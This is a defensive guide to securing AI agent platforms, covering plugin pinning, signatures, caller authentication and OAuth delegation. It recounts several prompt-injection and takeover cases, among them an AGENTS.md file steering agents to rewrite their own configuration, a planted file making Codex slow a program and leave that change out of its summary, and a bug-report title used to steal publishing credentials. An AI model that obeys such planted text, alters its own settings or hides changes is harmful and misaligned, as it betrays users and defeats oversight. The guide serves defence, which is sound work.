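Pinning fixes an installed plugin to the exact version someone reviewed. Most plugin code is stored in Git, a system that records each snapshot of a project as a commit. Git computes a 40-character identifier, called a hash, from the commit's contents and history, so a change to any file produces a different hash. Pinning to a version label such as "1.4" gives less protection, because the publisher can attach the same label to different code. Red Hat warns that without a pin, reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is on its main branch at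 that moment.

A pin covers only the files in the commit. It doesn't cover pages that the instructions link to, or packages that a setup script downloads later unless the plugin pins those too. If `lookup_invoice` runs on the publisher's server, the company can compare the tool's description with the reviewed one, but it has no code to pin and cannot tell when the publisher changes the code. This is a strong reason to run the plugin on the company's own machine.

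### How Plugin4Shell got past the pin

On 17 September 2026 AIR published details of a flaw in four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, each agent requested the pinned commit but never checked that it had received it. Git can interpret the same request in more than one way, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code. The agent then installed that code and reported that it had used the pinned commit.

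An attacker first needed control of the repository, either as a dishonest author or through a stolen account. If automatic updates were on, the victim then didn't have to do anything (Sakis, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). AIR's figure of millions of vulnerable agents is an estimate of how many people were exposed, not a count of attacks.

The repair is small. According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, it takes one line of code: after fetching the plugin, work out which commit is actually there and stop unless it matches the pin. A marketplace cannot do this for its users, because the agent fetches the code itself. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September and found this:

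| Product | Fixed version | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released 16 June; the release notes don't mention the fix |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a check on plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it and moved consumer users to another product in June |

AIR had told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of them and no CVE number, the public identifier that companies use to track software flaws. A company that updates only when release notes mention a security problem would therefore have had no reason to install the Claude Code fix. GitHub's documentation described a pinned Copilot plugin as safe from changes to the repository's branches. Owners should pin plugins but keep the agent software up to date, because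 the agent's code enforces the pin.

For a product without a fix, the company can point its pins only at repositories it controls, which removes the attacker's starting position. It can also make the missing comparison itself when it copies a plugin in:

```sh
# PIN is the full commit hash from the review record
actual=$(git -C "$PLUGIN_DIR" rev-parse HEAD)
if [ "$actual" != "$PIN" ]; then
  echo "Plugin does not match the reviewed commit" >&2
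  exit 1
fi
```

The check has to run before the agent loads the plugin. It confirms which commit Git fetched but doesn't detect later edits to the files. To detect those, the platform can record a hash of the whole plugin folder at review and compare it with a new one at each start.

### Hijacked repositories and clones that turn

Many marketplaces list the address of a plugin's repository but keep no copy of the code. If the author abandons or loses the account, someone else may be able to take over the address, and every later install or update then comes from the new owner. AIR calls this SkillJacking and, by its own count, it affected 925 skills already in use and 134,000 agents. The users had not chosen bad plugins, but nobody had checked whether each repository still had the same owner as at review.

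With Zenity's clones, by contrast, the same attackers were in control throughout and added the malicious code after people had started to install them. A company that had pinned a clean version would have kept running clean code until it accepted an update, provided its agent verified the pin.

Each update therefore needs a new review. Automatic updates skip this review, so the platform should turn them off for plugins. The reviewer can compare the two versions and focus on changes, such as a new web address, script, tool description or request for access. The reviewer should also confirm who owns the repository and every linked address. If a domain expires or the publisher sells the project, the company needs to review the plugin again, even though the installed files are the same.

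Removing a plugin from the marketplace doesn't remove it from a company's machines. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity reporting them, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, but copies could remain in other repositories and on users' computers. Anyone who had installed one had to delete it by hand, and a company can do that quickly only if it has a list of what it installed and where.

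### Keeping the agent out of its own configuration

All of these checks depend on a few settings: which plugins to load, where to get them, which versions to accept and whether to update them. An agent that can edit those settings can undo the review, and so can anyone who steers the agent.

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported such an attack on a customer's computer. A coding agent tried to install a known malicious package in the middle of a session. The instruction came from a file named `AGENTS.md` in the Downloads folder, where the user had started the agent. Coding agents look for a file of that name in their working folder and follow it as project instructions. This one led the agent to rewrite its own configuration, which could have let the attacker run code or obtain the user's login token. Forever Security's software stopped the installation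 before any code ran.

Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. A web page is a plausible source, because Forever Security showed that one can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Forever Security also reproduced the whole attack on both Codex and Claude Code.

Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. One figure is also unclear, because the company's report uses "half" both for the share of companies whose employees use these assistants and for the share of customers who run an agent inside the Downloads folder.

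Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. This fairly describes reading the file, but it is less convincing for the next step, since a platform can store its settings where the agent has no permission to write.

Two other cases had the same gap. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a compromised code library wrote an instruction file that made Codex slow down the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. In Adversa AI's *SymJack*, a developer approved what looked like copying a video into a documentation folder. The copy changed the agent's tool-server settings, and the agent launched the attacker's server when it next started. The approval prompt showed the requested destination, but nothing checked where the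 data would go.

For the accounts agent, an administrator's account should own the plugin list, the pins, the tool-server settings and the standing instructions. The agent's account should only be able to read them. The agent can propose a change, which an administrator reviews like any other plugin request. The platform should also start the agent in an empty folder and save email attachments somewhere else. Otherwise a supplier could attach a file with the same name as an instruction file and have the agent load it as instructions.

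### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a file by using a private key to compute a value from its contents. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those contents. This check catches impostors who lack the key and changes made after signing. A valid signature doesn't establish that the signer is honest or the code is safe.

A campaign that AIR named TrojanPony, still active in November 2026, used a genuine signature to hide malware. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes fake copies of popular skills that included the real, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious library that the attacker had put in the same folder. The signature covered the updater but not the library. A signature over the whole package, with a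 rule to reject any file it doesn't cover, would have prevented an attacker from adding a library to someone else's signed package, but not from signing a malicious package of their own.

AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malicious files on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks, copies that users make on GitHub, so there were far fewer separate sources. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had changed them with a stolen GitHub token. If those projects had signed each new version automatically, they might have signed the attacker's changes too. One of the skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three independent audits.

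A signature check confirms who published a plugin, but it will pass for any new version that publisher signs, including a malicious one. Pinning allows only one version of the plugin but doesn't verify who published it. A company can check the signature when a plugin arrives, to rule out an impostor, and rely on the pin from then on.

### A private catalogue or an open marketplace

An open marketplace costs the company nothing to run and offers far more plugins than the company's staff could review. New versions, including security fixes, arrive quickly, and the marketplace operator can remove a bad plugin for everyone at once. But strangers decide which plugins to accept, and ClawHub's record shows how many bad ones can get through.

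A private catalogue is a company's list of approved plugins, from which its agents install. It gives the company one place to review, pin and remove plugins. It protects best when it holds copies of the reviewed files, because the company then keeps the reviewed code even if the original repository changes hands or disappears. A catalogue that only links to public repositories still depends on their owners, and Plugin4Shell worked against organisations that had reviewed and pinned their plugins in this way.

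Running the catalogue mainly takes staff time. If thirty plugins each release one update a month and a review takes an hour, reviews will take thirty hours a month, most of one person's working week. Reviews also delay security fixes, so urgent ones need a faster route through the same checks. Someone also has to follow reports of malicious plugins, because removing a plugin from a marketplace won't remove the company's copies. And if reviews take too long, staff may install unreviewed plugins on their own computers, which the catalogue was meant to prevent.

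The argument for a private catalogue is based on how the 2026 attacks worked. The vendors' figures don't compare companies with and without a private catalogue, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A catalogue is easiest to justify for agents that can spend money, change records or read confidential data, which usually have a short list of plugins. A team that tries out plugins on test data, with no company credentials on the machine, can reasonably use an open marketplace.

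Hoppe goes further and concludes that the best protection is to write one's own skills. `lookup_invoice` performs one read from one archive, so the company's developers could probably write it in less time than they would spend reviewing a stranger's version and every update to it. Writing a large plugin themselves would be too much work.

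## Checking who is starting a workflow

A company can review and pin every plugin and still lose money if an outsider can start its payment workflow directly. The workflow must therefore authenticate the caller before any step runs.

### Finding every way in

The owner can begin with the workflow's settings, which usually list its schedule and web address. That list is rarely complete, because the platform may add a test address or an interface for other agents, and code elsewhere in the company may put jobs on the workflow's queue. To find these other routes, the owner can group the runs in the workflow's history by what started them and investigate any that didn't come through a listed route. Unused routes won't appear in the history, so the owner also needs the vendor's list of every address the server responds to, and should call each one from outside the company's network without credentials.

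| Way in | What proves the caller's identity | If the proof is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The user's login session, which the platform's code attaches to the call | Start nothing and ask the user to log in |
| Web request | A signature made with a key that belongs to that sender | Refuse the request and log it |
| Schedule | The scheduler's own credential, plus a record of who created the schedule | Skip the run and alert the owner |
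| Repository event | The code host's signature, plus the author's permissions in the repository | Run without credentials, or wait for a maintainer |
| Another agent | That agent's credential, plus the identity of the person it is working for, usually in an OAuth token | Refuse, and never fall back on the agent's own rights |
| Test endpoint | The same proof as the live route | Refuse, or better, remove the endpoint from live servers |

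An email address or employee number identifies an account, but anyone can type one, so neither proves who is calling. A model's statement that the user is the finance director does not prove it either. The workflow should refuse any call without proof of identity, even if the proof is missing because of a fault on the company's side, such as a key that someone forgot to configure.

### BodySnatcher

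ServiceNow sells an online platform that companies use for IT requests, staff records and other internal work. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni reported a flaw that let someone without an account impersonate any user of a customer's ServiceNow system by giving that user's email address. By impersonating an administrator, an attacker could make an AI agent create a new account with full administrator rights. Costello called the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

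MITRE's public record (2026) lists the vulnerability's severity as 9.3 out of 10, with no known exploitation as of January 2026. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. That ranking is AppOmni's own, but ServiceNow confirmed that the flaw allowed impersonation and credited Costello with finding it.

The entry point was the Virtual Agent API, through which services such as Slack pass messages to ServiceNow's chatbot. For each connected service, a provider record defines how the service authenticates and how ServiceNow matches the service's users to its own accounts. When ServiceNow extended this API to AI agents, it added new providers with weak authentication and weak user matching.

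The new providers used the same fixed secret on every customer's system, so anyone who learned it could use it on any system where those providers were active. A different secret for each customer would have stopped an outsider at this point. The secret alone did not give the sender any user's rights, because ServiceNow still treated the sender as an unknown outside party.

The providers then linked the sender to whichever account matched the email address in the message, without asking for a password or a code. A second factor at this step, such as a code from the user's authenticator app, would have stopped the attack even if the attacker had the secret. With only these two faults, an attacker could do little more than send support staff a deceptive message in someone else's name, because the replies went to a preset address where the attacker could not read them.

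ServiceNow's separate interface for outside agents required a login. It converted each request into the chatbot's format and added the identifier of an internal workflow that runs AI agents. A sender could avoid the login by naming the same workflow in a request to the Virtual Agent API. Any active agent would then run if the impersonated user had the necessary permissions, even if nobody had deployed it to a suitable channel. Customers generally believed that agents could run without being deployed only during testing. The code that runs agents should have checked that the agent was deployed to the channel the request came from.

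ServiceNow installed example agents with the product, and one could create a record in any table. It had the same identifier on every customer's system. ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles as records, so this agent could create an administrator account. Blocking its tool from the user and role tables would have prevented that. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it accepted the answer through the same impersonated conversation, so the attacker could approve the request without seeing it.

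### What ServiceNow's fix left to customers

ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025, a week after the report, according to The Hacker News. Customers who run the software themselves had to install Now Assist AI Agents 5.1.18 or 5.2.19, and Virtual Agent API 3.15.2 or 4.0.4. All earlier versions of the Virtual Agent API are vulnerable. AppOmni lists 5.0.24 as the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents, while MITRE's record lists 5.0.26, so assuming the earlier one is safer.

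| Link in the chain | Check that would have broken it | ServiceNow's fix | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | A separate secret for each customer | Replaced the secrets | Look for shared or fixed secrets in its own integrations |
| Email address as proof | A second factor when linking an account | None that AppOmni reports | Require the second factor for every provider |
| Internal route to agents | Confirm that the agent is deployed to this channel | None that AppOmni reports | Switch off agents that nobody uses |
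| Sample agent | Limit which tables its tool can write to | Removed the agent | Review custom agents with similar power |

Requiring the second factor involves both changing a setting and having the provider's linking script carry out the check. AppOmni also warns against relying on company-wide single sign-on, because an attacker who controls a powerful agent could tell it to allow other logins or to open a new way in that needs no login.

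Updating to the October versions is no longer enough. The Hacker News' *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (2026) reports that ServiceNow patched four more flaws in August 2026. Three of them had the maximum severity score and could let callers without a login run code or reach data.

### Langflow and callers who never logged in

BodySnatcher depended on several faults chained together. The problem in Langflow, a popular open-source tool for building agents and workflows, was simpler. In 2026, its server repeatedly ran code for people who had not logged in.

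Langflow has an endpoint that, by design, lets visitors run public workflows without logging in. But it also let visitors submit a replacement definition of the workflow, which could contain Python code that the server then executed. The server should have run only the version the owner had saved.

The project published an advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-33017, on 17 March. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack came about 20 hours later, before any public exploit code existed. Attackers later searched for passwords and keys. Sysdig, which sells attack-detection software, saw these attacks on its own decoy servers, so its report doesn't show how many real companies lost data. The flaw was on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities by 25 March, according to the vulnerability database GCVE.

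A later safeguard at the same address blocked components on a forbidden list. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026), the list omitted several components that could run code, so versions up to 1.10.1 were still open to attack. Hardy's objection to lists of forbidden file names applies here too.

Other flaws gave strangers an administrator's rights. Langflow's automatic login, meant for developers working alone, was on by default. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) explains that the server would issue a long-lived administrator token to anyone who could reach it. IBM's *Security Bulletin* of 21 August describes another flaw, in which the code listed the settings that required a caller to have a key but left out the default setting. If one optional feature was switched on, a caller without a key became the administrator.

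| Flaw | Missing check | Affected versions | Fixed in | Evidence of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33497 | Stop strangers reading the key that signs logins | Before 1.7.1 | 1.7.1 | CrowdSec counted attempts from 275 addresses in August |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Refuse code supplied by a visitor | Before 1.9.0 | 1.9.0 | Attacks on Sysdig's decoys; on CISA's list |
| CVE-2026-9103 | Require a login before issuing a token | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | 1.10.1 | CISA lists CVE-2026-9198, a chain that includes it |
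| CVE-2026-18891 | Refuse callers without a key | 1.0.0 to 1.11.1 | 1.11.2 | None in IBM's bulletin |
| CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | Authenticate callers; refuse their code | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | 1.13.0 | Neither on CISA's list at 30 October |

The count in the first row comes from another vendor's report, CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), and covers attempted break-ins, not successful ones. Even after an upgrade fixes that flaw, an attacker who has already copied the signing key can keep making valid logins until the owner replaces the key. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which lets callers run code without logging in.

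According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), Langflow 1.13.0 was the only fix for the October flaws, and IBM offered no workaround. A public testing tool could already list the tools on a vulnerable server without credentials. Version 1.13 turns automatic login off by default. An owner should install at least that version, put the server behind a gateway that requires a login, and replace every credential stored on a server that strangers could reach. The gateway is worth having even on a fully updated server because so many earlier repairs were incomplete.

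### Proof the agent cannot supply

In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant for locked-out users. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video the hackers released in which someone asks the assistant to link a new email address to an account. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the code allows a password reset. The attackers briefly defaced the Obama White House account, among others.

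Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the assistant worked as intended and attributes the attack to a bug in separate code, which did not check that the email address in the request matched the one on the account. The distinction matters for repairing the code, but the check would have stopped the attack wherever Meta had put it. Accounts with two-factor login were safe because a new password alone was not enough to log in.

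The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its figure for that state an upper bound because some of the logins may have been by the account owners themselves.

A tool that changes account details cannot rely on the agent's input to establish who the user is. In a request to change an email address, for example, the agent takes the username and new address from the conversation, where an attacker could have supplied both. If the tool also accepts a field stating that the agent has verified the user, an attacker only has to persuade the model to fill it in. Proof of identity has to reach the tool outside the chat, for example through a code that is sent to the address already on the account and that the user enters on a separate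 page. If the user pastes the code into the chat instead, it enters the model's context and the agent could use it for something else.

AI Village's *Meta AI Agent Account Takeover* compares three ways to do this. The agent can only start the ordinary recovery process, which the user then completes alone. Alternatively, the tool can hold the change until the user confirms it with a code the agent never sees. The article favours the third option, sending every call through a policy check, which applies the same requirement to all sensitive tools.

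An attacker who can't finish a change can still trigger dozens of genuine security emails to the victim, then send a fake one that the victim is more likely to believe. The platform should limit requests and merge repeated ones. A policy check can also confirm that the user owns the account named in one field while the tool changes the account named in another.

For the accounts agent, the equivalent tool is `update_supplier`. When an emailed request would change a supplier's bank details, the tool should save the change as pending. Staff then check it with the supplier using contact details they already had, since a phone number in the email could belong to an attacker. Once they have confirmed the change, they approve it in the accounting system with a login the agent doesn't have.

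### Repository events and strangers' text

Sites that host code can start a workflow whenever someone reports a bug, comments or proposes a change. Many projects now use this to have an agent sort new bug reports. The site's signature proves that the event happened, but on a public project anyone with a free account could have triggered it.

In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed a vulnerability in Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline had a workflow that gave the title of each new bug report to a model that could run commands. The software behind the workflow normally responds only to people with write access to the repository, but Cline had opened it to everyone. This workflow also shared a store of saved build files with the one that published Cline's releases, so an attacker could use text in a bug report to steal the publishing credentials. On 17 February,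 eight days after Khan's disclosure, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line package, which installed the OpenClaw agent on users' computers.

Checking that the author had write access before starting the agent would have kept strangers out. Some projects want an agent to read strangers' reports, and they can run it without credentials, the ability to run commands, or build files shared with other workflows. The agent can suggest a label, and separate code can apply it after checking that it is on a fixed list. If a report needs an agent with more permissions, a maintainer can start that agent after reading the report.

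The accounts team faces the same risk if it keeps the payment workflow's definition in a repository. A proposed change should not run with the live payment credentials until someone with authority over payments has approved it.

### Signing web requests and refusing copies

A secret web address is weak protection for the purchasing system's requests, because addresses end up in logs and emails. A signature is better. The purchasing system and the platform share a key, which the purchasing system uses to compute a code from the exact contents of each request. The platform repeats the calculation and refuses the request if the codes differ. This stops anyone without the key from forging a request or altering a genuine one.

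An attacker who obtains a copy of a genuine request could still send it again with a valid signature, which is called a replay attack. To prevent this, the sender includes the time and a unique number in the signed contents, and the receiver refuses any request that is old or whose number has already been used. The signed contents should also name the workflow, so that an attacker can't use a request signed for one workflow to start another.

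```python
def accept(sender, body, signature):
    key = KEYS.get(sender)                  # a separate key for each sender
    if not key:
        raise Refused("unknown sender")

    expected = hmac.new(key, body, hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()
    if not hmac.compare_digest(expected, signature):
        raise Refused("wrong signature")

    message = json.loads(body)              # read only after the check
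    if message["workflow"] != "supplier-payment":
        raise Refused("signed for another workflow")
    if abs(time.time() - message["sent_at"]) > 300:
        raise Refused("too old, or clock is wrong")
    if not USED.add_if_new(sender, message["request_id"], keep_seconds=900):
        raise Refused("already used")
    return message
```

The code computes the signature over the bytes as they arrived, because reading the message and writing it out again can change the spacing. `compare_digest` takes the same time wherever the first difference falls, so an attacker can't guess the signature piece by piece from response times. `add_if_new` must check and store the number in one operation, or two copies of a request that arrive together could both pass. The platform keeps each number for longer than the request stays valid.

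Replay protection doesn't prevent every double payment. If the purchasing system gets no answer, it may send a new request with a new number for the same delivery. The workflow therefore also needs a ledger rule that allows only one payment per invoice. A signature also can't show that a request's contents are true, because someone who enters a false delivery in the purchasing system will produce a correctly signed request.

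### Rules for the payment workflow

The payment workflow should accept the three callers the company has chosen and refuse all others. Each caller needs its own credential, so that the company can cancel one without stopping the others. Each should be able to start only the workflows its job requires.

| Caller | Proof at the workflow's entry | What the caller may start |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Login session with a second factor, attached by the platform | Payments within the clerk's own approval limit |
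| Nightly schedule | Its own credential, with a named employee responsible for it | Payments that match both a purchase order and a delivery |
| Purchasing system | Signed request, recent and not used before | A check on one purchase order, with the amount and bank account taken from company records |
| Another agent, a test address or an unknown sender | None accepted | Nothing |

The agent calls the workflow on the clerk's behalf, so the platform's code has to attach the clerk's identity to the call. If the workflow receives only the agent's service account, it can't apply the clerk's limit and should refuse the call. If the employee responsible for the schedule leaves the company, the schedule should stop until someone else takes it over.

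Platforms should deny access by default. A new workflow should have no entry point until an administrator adds one, and the server should not start if a signing key is missing. Langflow instead enabled automatic login by default, which exposed every owner who didn't know about the setting.

If a supplier of accounting software runs the platform for many customers, each customer and each test system needs its own keys. The company can try its test key on the live workflow, which should reject it. IBM (2026) disclosed in July that Langflow versions up to 1.10.1 contained hard-coded credentials, so a buyer should also ask whether the vendor's product contains any.

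A company should regularly remove unused agents, because an agent can be reachable even when no chat channel offers it. ServiceNow's management tool flags agents that nobody has used for 90 days, which is a reasonable point to switch them off. The company should remove vendors' sample agents on the day of installation. It should then cancel the credentials that each removed agent used, since someone can still use a forgotten key to start a payment after the agent is gone.

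## Passing a user's authority to a tool

The platform may have authenticated the clerk, but the accounting system receives only the agent's service account credentials. Each call must therefore include the clerk's identity and limits in a form the tool can check.

### Whose authority a call should use

A call can use the agent's permissions, the user's permissions, or only those that both have. Suppose the accounts agent can read and change supplier records but has no access to payroll:

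| Request | Agent's permissions | User's permissions | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk asks for a supplier's record | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A clerk with no right to change bank details asks to change them | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| While the agent works for the finance director, an email leads it to export the payroll | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |

When an agent acts through a shared service account, only the agent's permissions apply. The account needs every permission that any of its users needs, so each user can use the others' permissions through the agent, as the Tymshare user did with the compiler's. Applying only the user's permissions prevents this but lets an attacker do everything the finance director can. The best default is to allow only what both the agent's and the user's permissions allow. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage agents* describes a commercial product that follows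 this rule. Its agents can use only the actions assigned to them, within the limits of the user's permissions.

Limiting the agent to permissions it shares with the user still allows calls the user didn't want. If a clerk and the agent may both start payments, an email can lead the agent to start one too early. A nightly scheduled run has no user whose permissions limit it, so its own credential should carry very few permissions.

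*AI Identity* (2026) describes two shortcuts that developers often take, in which the agent either reuses the user's own token or holds a broad, permanent key. Both make it hard to tell afterwards who did what, because the log shows only the user or only the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token with two identities, one for the user who delegated the authority and one for the agent using it.

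### How the agent gets a token

Suppose the company puts `get_supplier` and `update_supplier` on a remote tool server at `accounting.example.com`. MCP controls access to such servers with OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) distinguishes four roles. The clerk lends the authority, and the platform is the client that uses it. The company's login service is the authorisation server, which issues the tokens, and the accounting server checks each one.

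Under the specification of 28 July 2026, the platform first sends a request without a token. The accounting server refuses it with status 401 and points to a document listing the authorisation servers it trusts. The platform then fetches the login service's description to learn where to send the clerk. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer (the authorisation server's identifier) in that description to match the one in the address the platform used to find it. If they differ, the platform must ignore the description.

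During discovery, a stranger's tool server supplies some of the addresses the platform contacts, so it could direct the platform to a private server inside the company. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore advises blocking private network addresses at this stage.

The platform also needs an identifier that the login service recognises. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) tells clients to use an existing registration if they have one. Otherwise, a client can publish a small file at a web address it controls, listing its name and the addresses where the login service may return the user. An older method, in which clients register themselves automatically, is deprecated but still available for login services that don't support the newer one.

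The company controls both the platform and the login service, so an administrator should register the accounts agent in advance. When the login service doesn't already know the client, the published file proves only that someone controls a web domain. If the return address is on the user's computer, another program on that computer can pose as the client, and the consent page will show the genuine client's name.

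Next, the platform opens the login service's page in the clerk's browser. The platform's request names the accounting server in a `resource` field, lists the scopes it wants, and includes a hash of a newly generated secret. The clerk logs in, sees which client is requesting access, and approves. The login service then sends a one-time code back through the browser. The platform exchanges the code and the secret for an access token, so someone who intercepts only the code can't redeem it.

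The platform's code then attaches the token to every request it sends to the accounting server. The model doesn't need the token, so the platform should keep it out of the model's context.

### A token for the accounts agent

Many authorisation servers issue tokens as signed JSON. After the clerk approves access to supplier records, the token might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
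  "sub": "clerk-1182",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" },
  "aud": "https://accounting.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "suppliers:read",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796116200
}
```

`iss` is the issuer, `sub` is the clerk and `act` is the agent acting for the clerk. `aud` is the audience, the only server that should accept the token. `scope` lists the permitted operations, and the last two fields limit the token to ten minutes. MCP doesn't require the `act` field, so the company has to configure its login service to add it.

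A scope limits the application, but it doesn't define what the user may do, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out. The clerk might be allowed to see only domestic suppliers, for example, and `suppliers:read` doesn't record that. The accounting server has to check both:

```python
def authorise(token, operation, record):
    # verify() checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry
    claims = verify(token,
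                    issuer="https://login.example.com",
                    audience="https://accounting.example.com/mcp")

    if operation.scope not in claims["scope"].split():
        raise InsufficientScope(operation.scope)

    if not user_may(claims["sub"], operation.name, record):
        raise Forbidden("this user lacks the right")

    return claims["sub"], claims["act"]["sub"]   # log both
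```

The scope check applies the agent's limit and `user_may` applies the clerk's, so a call succeeds only if both allow it. The server should take the user's identity from the verified token, never from an argument the model wrote. It also must not treat knowledge of a reference it hands out, such as a payment batch number, as permission to change the batch, because another user could guess or copy the number.

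### The wrong server and the missing scope

Suppose a fault in the platform sends this token to the invoice-lookup server at `invoices.example.com`. An honest publisher's server would reject it with status 401 because `aud` contains another server's address, but a dishonest publisher could keep the token and present it to the accounting server, which would accept it because the audience is correct. The platform therefore has to store each token with its intended server's address and send it only there, even when several servers share one login service. The ten-minute limit reduces the damage if the platform gets this wrong.

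The audience field protects against a different attack. The clerk has also authorised the invoice server, so its publisher legitimately receives tokens whose audience is `invoices.example.com`. If the publisher sends one of these tokens to the accounting server, that server must refuse it. Dissanayaka, who works for the identity-software company WSO2, calls failures of this check the most common exploit in production, though the article gives no figures.

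Now suppose the token goes to the right server, but the model calls `update_supplier`. The token is valid and lacks the scope for that operation, so the server answers:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="suppliers:write",
  resource_metadata="https://accounting.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

When a call is refused because the token lacks a scope, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* advises a client acting for a user to make a step-up request. The client asks the authorisation server for a new token with both the missing scope and the scopes it already requested, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. It should retry only a few times before treating the refusal as final.

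Step-up requests let an agent start with little access, but an attacker can trigger them too. If a supplier's email leads the model to call `update_supplier`, the clerk sees a genuine consent page from the company's login service and may approve it out of habit. The login service should refuse to grant this agent `suppliers:write` even if the clerk approves it. If an agent occasionally needs a scope, the platform should discard the wider token after the task, because later calls could also use it.

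Server operators can also undermine scopes in how they publish them. If the first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope on the server's public list, so an operator who lists them all will receive tokens with full access. The same guidance warns against catch-all scopes such as `full-access`, since whoever steals such a token can use every tool on the server.

### Why a server must not forward the token

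The accounting server may need to fetch payments from a separate ledger service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to obtain a separate token from the ledger's authorisation server and forbids it from forwarding the clerk's token, even though forwarding would be easier.

Forwarding a token works only if the ledger accepts tokens meant for the accounting server. This means the ledger isn't checking each token's audience, so a token stolen from any other service might also give access to it. The ledger's log may also attribute the request to someone other than the server that sent it. If the accounting server forwards tokens without validating them, someone with a stolen token can use the server to reach the ledger's data.

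Even with a separate token, the accounting server becomes the confused deputy in place of the agent if it reads the ledger with one powerful account of its own. Token exchange avoids this. The accounting server sends the authorisation server its own credential and the token it received, and gets back a new token for the ledger. The new token still has the clerk in `sub`, with the accounting server in `act`, so the ledger can apply the clerk's limits.

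An attacker's client can similarly benefit from approval the user gave to another client. Some tool servers connect many clients to one outside service under a single identifier. Once the user has approved that identifier, the outside service may skip its consent page the next time. The attack becomes possible if the tool server also lets new clients register and doesn't ask the user about each one. The specification requires such a server to record which clients each user has approved. Before contacting the outside service, the server must show the user the new client's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the token.

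### Checking which authorisation server replied

A platform with plugins from several publishers deals with several authorisation servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the platform to send them a code or token that an honest server issued. The secret behind the one-time code doesn't prevent this, because the platform sends the secret to the attacker along with the code.

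To prevent a mix-up, the platform records the expected issuer before it sends the clerk to log in. It then compares that record with the `iss` value in the reply before it sends the code anywhere:

| Does the authorisation server advertise that it sends `iss`? | Is `iss` in the reply? | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue only if it matches the record exactly |
| Yes | No | Reject the reply |
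| No | Yes | Continue only if it matches the record exactly |
| No | No | Continue, without this protection |

Earlier versions of MCP only encouraged the comparison. The weakness now is the case in the last row, because an honest authorisation server that never sends `iss` leaves its users exposed. The project expects a later version to make sending `iss` mandatory. Until then, a company can ask its identity provider whether it sends `iss`.

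Platforms must also store their client credentials separately for each issuer. If a tool server names a different authorisation server, the platform must not send the old credentials to the new one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that none of these ideas is new to OAuth, so a company's identity team should already understand most of the rules. They matter more here because one client may work with many servers run by different organisations.

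### What a valid token does not settle

Authorisation is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only servers that communicate over HTTP. The credentials a local server takes from its environment usually don't identify the user, so running `lookup_invoice` on the company's own machine, as advised earlier, may not show which clerk made a request. If access to the archive depends on which clerk is asking, the company can run the plugin on that machine as an HTTP server and require tokens. If every clerk may read every supplier invoice, a narrow read-only key is enough.

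A valid token also doesn't show that the user wanted a particular call. Dissanayaka writes that OAuth "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." The clerk consents once, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls, some of them prompted by an email.

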